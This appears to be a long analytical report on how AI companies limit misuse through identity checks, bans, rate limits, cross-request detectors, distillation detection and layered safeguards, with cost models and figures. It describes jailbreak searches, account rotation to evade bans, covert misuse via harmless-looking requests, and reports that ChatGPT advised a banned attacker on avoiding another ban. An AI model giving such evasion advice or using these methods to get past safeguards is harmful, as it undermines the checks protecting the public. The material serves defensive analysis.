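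An identity check doesn't prevent the use of stolen accounts, since the rightful owner has already passed it. The account's records lead investigators to the victim, so the check adds little to the thief's expected penalty. Hardware keys protect logins, but software normally uses a model through an API key, with nobody present to touch a device. No identity check on new accounts would have hindered the French-speaking hacktivist, who used only stolen API keys.

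Developers can limit the damage from stolen keys by letting customers restrict what each key may do, cap its spending and replace it regularly. These measures reduce how much an attacker gets from each stolen key. They shorten the life of the account in the cost formula, even if the developer doesn't recognize any harmful requests.

### What the ban figures count

Anthropic reports banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, 690,000 in the first half of 2025 and 1.45 million in the second half. The number rose to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. The table compares the first halves of 2025 and 2026, using figures from Anthropic (2025) and the company's 2026 update.

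| | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 690,000 | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 35,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans reversed on appeal | 1,000 | 42,000 |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 2.9% | 10.6% |

The sixteenfold rise in bans in a year is not evidence of an equal rise in misuse of Claude, because the count may now cover more kinds of violation. In 2025, the hub described bans only for violations of the Usage Policy, which sets out what people may do with Claude. The 2026 version adds violations of the company's terms of service and of its rules on supported regions. The total may therefore now include people banned only because of where they live, such as a student in Moscow who uses Claude for homework, as well as fraudsters.

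The figures also count accounts, not people. The attacker in the invented search would alone have accounted for 96 bans, and a company that makes new accounts cheap can ban the same person many times. The total rises with the number of users, and better detection raises it even if misuse stays constant. The totals leave out undetected misuse and don't indicate how serious the violations were. Anthropic's sample of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity is tiny compared with the millions of bans.

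The appeals give a rough idea of how many bans are wrongful. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, which suggests at least about that many mistakes, unless it sometimes shows leniency to people who broke a rule. If all bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, there would have been about 1.2 million mistakes. That is almost certainly too high, because innocent people have more reason to appeal than someone running many fake accounts. But some innocent users will give up or switch to another service instead of appealing, so the true number is probably between the two. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 2.9% to 10.6%, which may mean that Anthropic's bans became less accurate or that it became more willing to correct them.

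### When a ban does not stop the person

Some banned users come back, as the operator of the banned life-science platform did within days. OpenAI tries to prevent this. In August 2026, TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reported that the company had banned a Cambodian scam operation's accounts and blocked new registrations.

The most serious known case is the shooting at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account eight months earlier without telling the police, and missed the attacker's second account. Fortune (2026) repeats a *Wall Street Journal* report that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities and decided against it. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) covers lawsuits alleging that the company's global affairs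 team overruled recommendations to contact police, which OpenAI denies.

According to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026), ChatGPT also gave the attacker advice on avoiding another ban. If that is right, the model weakened a control that was supposed to work regardless of its behavior. Training the model to decline such questions would have made the ban somewhat harder to evade, but it could not have prevented the attacker from opening a second account.

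The ban removed one account but did nothing to reduce the danger the attacker posed to other people. It may have made the danger harder to see, because reviewers of the first account had no reason to connect it with the second. In O'Leary's letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI promised to improve its detection of returning users, prioritize the most dangerous ones and set up a direct contact with Canadian police. Its revised criteria no longer require a user to name the target, method and time of an attack.

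OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not disclose how many referrals led to arrests or charges. We can therefore infer little from the number about how accurate the referrals are.

Reporting a user to law enforcement can protect a victim when closing the user's account would not. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *USA Today* story, describes a Florida man who told ChatGPT that he planned to kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI informed the FBI, and the local police found that he had also been harassing her. They arrested him in May, and in August he pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking.

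In the other case, which Rijo recounts, Brazilian authorities accused a farmer of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. They held him for 54 days and then released him with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that investigators received his messages but none of ChatGPT's replies. The Florida police also received only one side of the conversation. Without the replies, it is harder to tell whether a user was making a plan, writing fiction or responding to something the model had suggested.

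### Privacy and exclusion

An identity check collects sensitive data from many people to deter a few. TechRadar reported that users began to worry about this as soon as Anthropic announced its checks. Anthropic promises not to train models on the documents or copy the images from its contractor's systems, although its staff can view the records there, for example to review an appeal. These promises reduce the risk, but a leak would still expose people's passports and faces. People may also be less willing to ask about their health, their politics or their employer's misconduct if the company knows their name.

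Some people cannot pass the check. Anthropic does not accept temporary paper IDs or digital driver's licenses, so someone who has lost a passport or is waiting for a permanent document may not get access. OpenAI's program for security researchers requires a paid plan and a hardware key, which is a small expense for a company but may deter a student or volunteer.

Identity checks also make wrongful bans worse. A wrongly banned user can replace an anonymous account for a few cents, but may have no second identity with which to replace a verified one, and an honest person is less likely than a criminal to buy one. A company that makes its bans harder to escape therefore needs faster and more careful appeals.

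Excluding legitimate users is easiest to justify when identity checks cover only a small set of dangerous capabilities. Suppose a service has 10 million users, of whom 1% cannot or will not show an ID. Checking everyone would exclude 100,000 people, most of whom wanted help with letters or homework. If only 20,000 users need advanced virology, checking just that group would exclude about 200, few enough for the company to consider their cases individually. An attacker seeking help with a biological weapon would face the same check either way. The choice is harder for fraud, because scammers need only the ordinary writing skills that everyone else uses, and a check limited to dangerous subjects would not apply to them.

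## Rate limits and detection across many requests

A rate limit makes an attacker need more accounts, and an identity check makes each of those accounts more expensive. A service can limit requests, tokens or spending for each account, payment method or internet address. A cap on tokens or spending roughly tracks the computation used, but a cap on requests counts a one-line question the same as a 300-page document. A cap per address can catch someone who opens ten accounts on one computer, but it can also lock out students who share a university's network.

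### What a limit does to a search

Suppose a service allows 50 requests per account per day. The invented jailbreak search from earlier, with its 1,900 attempts, would then take 38 days on one account or one day on 38 accounts. In general:

*accounts needed* = *attempts* / (*daily limit* × *days available*)

Thirty-eight accounts cost about $10 if each needs a US phone verification at $0.26, and $7,600 if each needs a synthetic identity at $200. A rate limit therefore raises an attacker's costs by roughly the price of the extra accounts. A patient attacker can avoid that expense by spreading the requests over a longer period.

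Rate limits and bans overlap. If each attempt has a 5% chance of getting the attacker's account banned, more than nine in ten accounts will be banned before they reach 50 attempts, so a limit of 50 attempts per account adds very little.

An AI lab that Anthropic caught copying Claude sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to find out which would make Claude reveal its reasoning. Most failed, and the lab used the successful techniques in a larger operation. If each account had been limited to 50 requests a day, the lab would have needed about 240 accounts to finish in a day, and verifying them by phone would have cost about $62.

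A cap of 50 messages a day would have forced the Chinese dating-app studio, which sent about 170,000 a day, to run some 3,400 accounts. But the same cap would badly hurt many honest customers. A bank that uses the same model to answer customers' questions might send just as many messages as the studio, and a programmer's AI agent can send hundreds of requests in an afternoon. A service can spare the bank by raising the limit for customers with a long payment history, but this makes the bank's API key more valuable to a thief, who would get the higher limit too.

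### Harm made from harmless answers

Rate limits do even less against an attacker who needs only a few dozen answers, especially if each one is harmless by itself. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, studied attackers who split a task between two models. The attacker gives the difficult parts, which are harmless on their own, to a capable, well-behaved model and the easy but plainly malicious parts to a weaker model without safeguards. These combinations produced hacking scripts, vulnerable code, explicit images and manipulative tweets at much higher rates than either model alone. Jones and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly aligned model can enable misuse without producing a malicious answer.

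Better training cannot prevent misuse that consists of ordinary requests, because answering those requests is the correct behavior. In one case that OpenAI reported, people used its models to apply for remote jobs under false identities, and much of the help they requested was with cover letters and interview questions. Nearly everyone who asks for a cover letter is applying honestly, so a model that refused would mostly fail legitimate users.

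The evidence of fraud is in the applicant's other requests, which may have been made under other names. A developer could give the model a user's earlier conversations, but the service would first need a deployment control that stores them and links them to the right person. The model would still not have access to what the user asked another company's model or an open model on their own computer. The model's character can help when the whole task takes place in a single conversation, because the model can then recognize where the requests are leading.

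*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025, revised April 2026) measured how much an attacker gains from this kind of misuse. The researchers needed questions that were too hard for a weak model and that a safe model would refuse. They had GPT-4.1 write several thousand candidates, then kept those for which strong models agreed on the answer, Claude Sonnet refused to help, and weak open models usually failed. Only 50 biology questions, all multiple-choice, remained.

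The simulated attacker had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that did little better than guessing on these questions, and could send a stronger model up to 12 requests per question. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly. Guessing would score about 25%, and scores below that reflect refusals.

| Stronger model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Harmless-looking requests |
|---|---|---|---|
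| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

GPT-5 resisted jailbreaks best, and it also showed the largest advantage for harmless-looking requests over jailbreaks. If training makes jailbreaks harder, attackers have more reason to use harmless-looking requests instead. Training still hindered attackers who did this, since GPT-5 answered only about half of those requests.

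The gain also depends on what the attacker already has. Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model, answered 73% of the questions both alone and with help from GPT-5. Help from Gemini 2.5 Pro raised its score by 12 percentage points. In a smaller test on cybersecurity, the gains were lower than in biology.

A rate limit would hardly have interfered. At 12 requests per question, the 50 questions take 600 requests, which one account limited to 50 requests a day could send in 12 days.

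### Remembering what a user asked before

The alternative is to judge a user's requests together. Brown and colleagues first tested how well a classifier does when it judges each request separately. They report its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1. Llama Guard 3, an open classifier from Meta, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the harmless-looking requests. After the researchers trained it on examples of both attacks, it reached 0.89 and 0.76.

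A simple form of memory gives the classifier each user's last 30 requests. But when a user sends many requests, older ones drop out before the classifier can compare them with new ones. Brown and colleagues therefore store the user's 30 requests with the highest harm scores, regardless of age. At each new request, a language model reads the stored list and labels the user harmful or benign. The service refuses all further requests from a user labeled harmful.

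The researchers tested this on simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 requests. With Llama 3 70B as the reader, memory raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. With the much smaller Llama Guard, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so memory helps little unless a fairly capable model reads it.

An AUC of 0.86 is still far too low for automatic bans. If the scores of attackers and innocent users follow bell curves of equal width, such a detector could catch about 78% of attackers while flagging 22% of innocent users. On a service with a million users, of whom 100 are attackers, it would catch 78 attackers and flag about 220,000 innocent people. A company could use it only to choose which accounts to examine more closely, preferably with a better model first. Llama 3 70B dates from 2024, and current models would probably do better.

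Another of the paper's results is less impressive than it looks. When one request in 4,000 was harmful and the detector was set to catch 90% of attacks, almost none of the flags on single requests were correct, compared with 17% of the flags with memory. But if these users also had at most 400 past requests, most of the supposed attackers would not have sent a single harmful one, and no detector could have recognized them. The 17% may mostly reflect how many of the simulated users were attackers. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms still rise a lot when harmful requests are rare.

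Companies must keep data to detect misuse across requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the company's 30-day retention rule partly by pointing to attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, a pattern that only shows up when requests are compared. A month is long enough to expose most slow searches. By the end of the 38-day search, Anthropic would have deleted the first eight days of records but would still have 1,500 attempts on file.

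Even a month of activity is not enough to establish what users intend. Anthropic recently reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. A sophisticated user can give every request a plausible purpose, so someone who knows the field and the institution has to judge their intent.

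### Linking accounts to one attacker

A memory for each account is much less useful if the attacker has many accounts. The 1,900 attempts would leave a long, conspicuous record on a single account, but only short records if they were spread across 38 accounts. Brown and colleagues assume that the provider can tell which requests come from the same person. They acknowledge that attackers may rotate accounts, but argue that this costs money and may create unusual patterns. They suggest stricter identity or payment checks, which would make the memory more useful.

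The best public evidence about linking accounts comes from cases of distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs. Developers routinely distill their own models, but Chinese labs that want to distill Claude have to get its outputs through resellers and false accounts because Anthropic does not serve China.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A typical prompt was a request for careful data analysis and would have looked innocent alone. The campaigns were recognizable because tens of thousands of similar prompts arrived from hundreds of accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. Anthropic compared internet addresses and the technical data attached to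 requests, and traced some accounts to individual researchers.

The September threat report describes larger campaigns:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | no figure |
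| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 |

These totals cover only what Anthropic detected, so the rise since February may partly reflect better detection. Anthropic also made the attributions itself, and it competes with these companies.

A rate limit is weak against a large pool of accounts. Xiaomi's accounts averaged about 13 requests a day. Moonshot's averaged about six during the ten-day operation in which the company passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude. A limit of 50 requests per account per day would have affected neither average. Under the same limit, Alibaba would have needed 60,000 accounts instead of 3,500 at its peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Phone verification for 60,000 accounts would have cost $15,600 at US prices, a trivial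 sum for Alibaba. Synthetic identities for them would have cost $12 million.

Finding the accounts used for distillation did not end the campaigns. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. In February, Anthropic described a reseller that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign in progress, but when Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

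Distillation is relatively easy to detect because it takes huge numbers of similar requests. Someone who needs 100 answers about a pathogen leaves no comparable pattern, so the fact that Anthropic found thousands of distillation accounts is weak evidence that it would find that person. But such a person is unlikely to have thousands of spare accounts, so a ban would disrupt them more than it would a distillation operation.

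Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organization before acting, so that it can remove them together. It blocks requests and bans the accounts when it is confident that they belong to a campaign, and weaker signs of resale can trigger an identity check. It has also made stolen answers less useful by having Claude give a summary of its reasoning, which is worse training material than the original reasoning. This lowers the attacker's payoff *V* in the decision rule and, unlike a ban, works even when Anthropic hasn't spotted the account.

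Classifiers also helped, at least in cybersecurity. Zhipu wanted to copy Fable 5's hacking ability but gave up because the model's cybersecurity safeguards interfered too much. Its staff switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

### Customers whose data the company does not keep

Banks, hospitals and law firms often require zero data retention, which means the AI company doesn't store their prompts or the answers. The company can still screen each request as it arrives, but can't compare it with earlier ones.

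Attackers can also use zero retention. The platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude sent their requests through a zero-retention service to hide the content. After Anthropic banned the associated accounts, the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners that offered zero retention.

The 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 applied even to customers who previously had zero retention. Many of them, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use the model on those terms. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a compromise that the company had worked out with more than 100 customers. Until the compromise was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention, so it gave up detection across their requests.

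Enterprise Frontier Safeguards opened as a public beta on November 23, 2026. The customer stores its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic for signs of stolen credentials or of attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that they can also detect an AI agent breaking into systems its user never asked it to touch. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud provider runs the monitoring.

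When the systems find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case," an alert that contains no prompts or answers. Anthropic's staff cannot read the conversations. Abdullahi (2026) explains in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the customer's own security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. The customer pays for the storage but not for the safeguards.

This arrangement suits cases where the customer is the victim. A bank wants to know if its API key has been stolen, and its security team can recognize unusual activity better than an outsider could. The bank's staff can also resolve false alarms without showing privileged documents to anyone new. Anthropic's announcement gives no figures on how many attacks the monitoring catches or how many alerts are false.

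It works much less well when the customer is the attacker. The operator of the virology platform would have received the alerts about its own users and could have ignored them or reported that nothing was wrong. Anthropic can reduce this risk by choosing carefully which customers are eligible, which again makes detection depend on knowing the customer. Separate storage may also make it harder to spot an attacker who spreads requests across keys stolen from several companies.

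According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI has designed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, but this one sends OpenAI itself a narrowly defined safety signal, without the prompts or answers behind it. OpenAI could therefore learn of a problem even if a malicious customer didn't report it. But it would have to decide whether to suspend a paying customer without seeing what the customer had asked.

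## Estimating how much risk the combined controls remove

An attacker faces all of a service's controls at once, so a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much misuse would remain with all of them in place. Red-team results alone don't provide that estimate. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that someone still has to decide how much protection is enough for a given level of risk.

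Clymer and colleagues propose making that decision with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Their hypothetical developer argues that an AI assistant with safeguards adds less than a chosen amount of expected harm per year. The argument covers only novices who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Novices are defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer would need a separate argument for states and skilled criminals.

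### From red-team hours to expected harm

The developer first asks experts to write a set of requests that a real harmful project would involve. Red-teamers then try to get the assistant to answer them, in any order and any wording. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as an answer from the same assistant without safeguards. A curve for each red-teamer shows how many requests they fulfilled after a given number of hours. The developer wants red-teamers to do at least as well as real novices, so it pays them well for success, gives them no shares in the company and lets them buy any jailbreak a novice could buy.

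The hours include the delay that each ban causes. The separate test of the identity checks provides an estimate of this delay, which experts then adjust to account for illegal methods that the testers can't use.

The test also has to account for patching. The hypothetical developer retrains its safeguards against new jailbreaks every 24 hours. A red-teamer with a new universal jailbreak could get through the whole list of requests before the next update, while the experts judged that a real novice could not make use of more than three answers a day. During the test, the developer therefore updates the safeguards after every three fulfilled requests or 24 hours, whichever comes first.

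An uplift model then converts time into risk:

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

*R* is the expected harm per year, *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the damage from each success. *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who invests time *t*, and *f*(*t*) is the distribution of how long attackers are willing to keep going. The integral is the average chance of success across attackers.

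There are three versions of the success curve: *p*₀ with no assistant, *p*₁ with an unguarded assistant and *p*₂ with a guarded one. Suppose a project needs *r* requests and an attacker can make use of *Q* answers a day. The work takes *r*/*Q* days with an unguarded assistant, and evading the safeguards takes another *E*(*r*) days. This gives:

*p*₂(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₁(*r*/*Q*)

In words, an attacker who faces safeguards reaches the same chance of success, but later. The uplift is the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant:

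*U* = *R*₂ − *R*₀

The paper's printed formula for *R*₀ appears to be wrong. It uses *p*₁, the curve for the unguarded assistant, but under the paper's definitions it should use *p*₀. Safeguards can only delay an attacker, so *p*₂ is never higher than *p*₁, and the printed formula could never give a positive uplift, however dangerous the assistant.

### An invented project

The following numbers are invented. Each year, 100 people start a harmful project that takes 30 days of work with an unguarded assistant. Of these, 20% are willing to work that long, and each person who finishes has a 5% chance of success. The expected number of successes is 100 × 20% × 5% = 1 per year.

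Evading the safeguards adds 60 days, for a total of 90. Only 4% of attackers are willing to spend that long, so the expected number of successes falls to 100 × 4% × 5% = 0.2 a year, or one every five years. The risk is one fifth of what it was, even though everyone who persists still gets past the safeguards.

If a typical attacker loses five accounts and needs three days to replace each one, bans add 15 days. To estimate how many people would continue for 105 days, we assume that every extra 60 days discourages four-fifths of those who remain, as in the step from 20% to 4%. We also assume that the project would take 180 days without an AI assistant.

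| Situation | Days needed | Share who persist | Successes per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 180 | 0.4% | 0.02 | – |
| Unguarded assistant | 30 | 20% | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Safeguards without bans | 90 | 4% | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Safeguards with bans | 105 | 2.7% | 0.13 | 0.12 |

Bans remove about a third of the risk that the other safeguards left. The misprinted formula would give an uplift of 0.13 − 1.00 = −0.87 in the last row, which would mean that releasing the assistant prevents almost one attack a year.

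If evasion took more than 150 days, the project would be quicker without the assistant, so making evasion even harder would prevent nothing.

### Comparing the next dollar

A developer can use the same model to decide what to improve next. For each option, it estimates:

(*expected harm prevented* − *added harm to legitimate users*) / *cost*

Suppose the developer in the invented example has another $1 million a year to spend. Training and classifiers both lengthen the search for a jailbreak, and a longer search also means the attacker loses another account. Better enforcement makes each account harder to replace.

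| Use of $1 million | Effect on the attacker | Days added | Successes prevented per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 6 more days of searching, 1 more lost account | 9 | 0.029 |
| Classifiers | 3 more days of searching, 1 more lost account | 6 | 0.020 |
| Enforcement | 5 days to replace each account instead of 3 | 10 | 0.031 |

Enforcement reduces the number of successful attacks more than the other two options do. If each successful attack would cause $1 billion of damage, enforcement prevents about $31 million of expected harm and is easily worth $1 million. If each would cause $10 million of damage, it prevents only about $310,000, so none of the three options is worth $1 million.

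Harm to legitimate users can change how the controls rank. If the damage is $1 billion and the stricter identity check costs excluded customers $5 million, the net benefit of enforcement falls to about $26 million. Training, at $29 million, is then the better choice if it causes no extra refusals of harmless requests.

The order can also change after the first purchase. Once an account takes five days to replace, the extra account the attacker loses because of training adds five days of delay instead of three, so training now adds 11 days in total. If a second $1 million for enforcement would add only one more day per account, or five days in total, the developer should spend that money on training. Each control makes the other more valuable, so a developer should compare them again after each improvement.

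A new safeguard also needs to be tested alongside the existing ones. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) does this for biology assistants. Two setups using an Opus model seemed to distinguish well between harmful and harmless requests, but this was due to the model provider's own safeguards. The safeguards added afterwards changed the results by −4.3 points in one setup and 0.0 in the other. A developer who looked only at the final results might have paid for protection it already had.

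Developers can't count on smarter models being harder to jailbreak. Davies found that scores on capability benchmarks explain only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks, and concluded that investment in safeguards matters more.

### How quickly a jailbreak needs fixing

All these estimates assume that the safeguards keep working. Clymer and colleagues also simulate what happens if someone releases a universal jailbreak. In the simulation, attackers start their projects at random times. Once the jailbreak appears, the assistant behaves as if it had no safeguards, and attackers who are partway through keep their progress and work faster.

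The risk rises gradually because a misuse project takes time even without safeguards. In the example, the risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit. The developer promises to fix the problem within a month of recognizing it, by improving the safeguards or, if that fails, by restricting access to the assistant. That leaves about two months to notice the jailbreak.

Neither figure is a general rule. The three-month figure depends on the simulation's inputs, and Clymer and colleagues call the one-month promise arbitrary. In the invented project, someone who starts on the day the jailbreak appears needs 30 days, so a fix on day 20 would come in time. But someone who had already done 20 days of the work would finish on day 10, before the fix. A one-month repair would be too slow to prevent harm that takes only a few days, and the paper leaves such cases as an open problem.

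Noticing a jailbreak can take longer than fixing it. The hypothetical developer keeps its red team searching after release, pays outsiders who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets when a novice could afford them. Real reporting channels are more limited. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers that offer a concrete way to report jailbreaks. To report weapons-related jailbreaks, a researcher must first be accepted into a bounty program and sign a nondisclosure agreement. If a report took two and a half months to arrive and the repair took another month, the developer would finish the repair two weeks after the risk exceeded the limit.

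Public reports can come much sooner than that. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reported that people had bypassed the model's cybersecurity restrictions within days of its release. But some bypasses are less serious than the simulated one. Willison notes that Anthropic described the jailbreak behind the US government's intervention as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak." An attacker whose bypass works on only a few requests still bears most of the evasion cost.

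How many attacks each fix covers matters, as well as how soon it arrives. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) compares fixing one attack at a time with fixing a whole family of related attacks. Suppose there are 100 working jailbreaks in ten equal families, and each test tries one of the 100 at random. By the paper's formulas, eliminating all 100 would take an average of 519 tests if each fix covered only the jailbreak found, and 29 if it covered the whole family.

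This calculation assumes that fixes work, that later updates don't undo them, and that no new jailbreaks become possible. If new features keep making new attacks possible, some jailbreaks may always remain, even if the developer eventually fixes each one.

### Guessed inputs and shared luck

Clymer and colleagues describe their uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain inputs. Experts have to estimate how many people will try, how long they will persist and how much damage a success would cause. If three inputs are multiplied together and each could be three times too high or too low, the result could be 27 times too high or too low. A developer can guard against this by choosing pessimistic values, but estimates that are too pessimistic would lead it to restrict models that are safe enough.

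Comparisons between controls are more reliable than the estimate of the total risk removed. The number of attempts and the damage per success affect the estimates for training, classifiers and enforcement equally, so errors in them do not change which option prevents the most harm. Errors in estimating how many attackers persist matter more. If 10% of attackers, rather than 4%, would continue for 90 days, the safeguards in the invented example would only halve the risk.

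Experiments could replace some of the guesses. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should measure harmful uplift by comparing what people in studies can do with a model and with conventional tools. Such studies could improve the estimates of *p*₀ and *p*₁. They would be less useful for estimating persistence, because paid participants do not have an attacker's motives.

The uplift model also treats attempts as independent and their number as fixed. A public jailbreak undermines both assumptions, since it helps many attackers at once and may attract new ones. With 100 independent attempts and 0.2 expected successes a year, the chance of at least one success each year is about 18%. The long-run average would be the same if 19 years without a success were followed by four successes in one year, after a shared jailbreak drew in 400 attackers. A government preparing for emergencies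 would care a great deal whether successes are spread out or clustered like this.

The safety case works best for harm that requires many requests, as does Greenblatt's calculation of the chance of catching an attacker, and for much the same reason. Suppose the 60 days of evasion in the invented example come from 100 requests that each take the same effort. An attacker who needed only five of those answers would spend three days on evasion, and the expected number of successes would fall only from 1 to 0.92. If the 60 days instead went into a single search for a universal jailbreak, the controls would protect better against this attacker, because the search would take as long for five answers as for 100. But an attacker who can buy a ready-made jailbreak might spend almost no time on evasion.

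### Layers that fail together

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that everyone recommends layers of defense but nobody works out what a layer is worth. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, it is tempting to multiply the rates and conclude that only 1% will get past both. That is right only if the layers fail independently. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for layers that judge the same input:

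*joint failure* = *q*₁*q*₂ + *ρ*√(*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)*q*₂(1 − *q*₂))

Here *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the shares of attacks that each layer misses, and *ρ* is the correlation between their failures. The table shows the result for two layers that each miss 10%. The last column assumes that an attacker's attempts are independent.

| Correlation | Attacks that pass both layers | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
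| 0 | 1% | 100 |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 27 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 18 |
| 1 | 10% | 10 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second layer still nearly halves the number of successful attacks, but the attacker needs only 18 attempts, compared with 100 at a correlation of 0. At a correlation of 1, the second layer adds nothing.

The difference grows with the number of layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail once in ten billion cases, but if they are perfectly correlated, this happens 10% of the time. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a safeguard that fails for different reasons from the rest, even if it fails more often. For example, if one layer misses 10% of attacks, adding a second that independently misses 30% would let 3% through. Adding one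 that misses only 10%, but whose failures have a correlation of 0.5 with the first layer's, would let 5.5% through.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small, older open model, first separately and then together. The strongest safeguard, a classifier called a guard model, cut the attack success rate from 74% to 3% on its own. All seven together cut it to 2%, so the other six added little that the test could detect.

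The separate tests suggested that, without the guard model, attacks would get past all six remaining layers on 47% of harmful requests. The actual figure was 57%, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone, so combining the layers delivered less than half of the expected improvement. Each layer also wrongly refused some harmless requests, and those errors accumulated. The combined layers refused 83% of harmless requests, while the separate tests had predicted 60%.

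Most of the overlap among the six weaker layers arose because some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others, whichever safeguard was in place, so similar safeguards are not necessarily the cause of the correlation. Combining layers that work differently may still help. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested filters for AI agents' actions, without attackers who adapted to them. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions, and 5.2% got past both. Only 1.3% got past both one of those judges and a set of fixed rules.

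The safety case avoids much of this problem because the red team attacks the refusals and classifiers together. If one jailbreak defeats both, the red team will need fewer hours and the estimated risk will be higher. But the time needed to replace a banned account comes from a separate test, and people who are good at finding jailbreaks may also be good at obtaining stolen accounts. Adding the average times for the two tasks could then overstate how long the most dangerous attackers need.

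Identity checks and rate limits don't interpret the text of a request, so wording that gets past both the model and its classifiers doesn't help an attacker get past these controls.

### Finding flaws or repairing breaches

Attackers can also adjust their effort to what the defender does. Majumdar and Chavan study this with a Stackelberg model, a game in which one side moves first and the other responds. The defender first decides how much to spend on finding flaws and on repairing breaches. The attacker sees this and decides how hard to search for a flaw. No breach occurs if the defender finds the flaw first, but if the attacker does, it profits until the defender repairs the breach.

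The attacker gives up if:

*discovery rate* × *repair rate* ≥ *v* × *r* / *c*

*v* is the attacker's gain per unit of time during a breach, *r* is how productive a unit of search effort is, and *c* is the cost of that unit. If *v* is 4 and both *r* and *c* are 1, the defender can deter the attacker by raising both of its rates to 2. Faster repair deters attackers because it leaves them less time to profit.

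The best split between discovery and repair depends on the cost of attacking. In the example below, both rates start at 1, and a unit of extra discovery costs half as much as a unit of extra repair. The units are arbitrary. The best rates at attack costs of 0.6 and 2 are calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Cost of attack effort | Best discovery rate | Best repair rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
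| 0.125 | 1 | 2.40 | Attacks continue |
| 0.25 | 1.21 | 2.30 | Attacks continue |
| 0.6 | 3.65 | 1.83 | Attacker deterred |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Attacker deterred |
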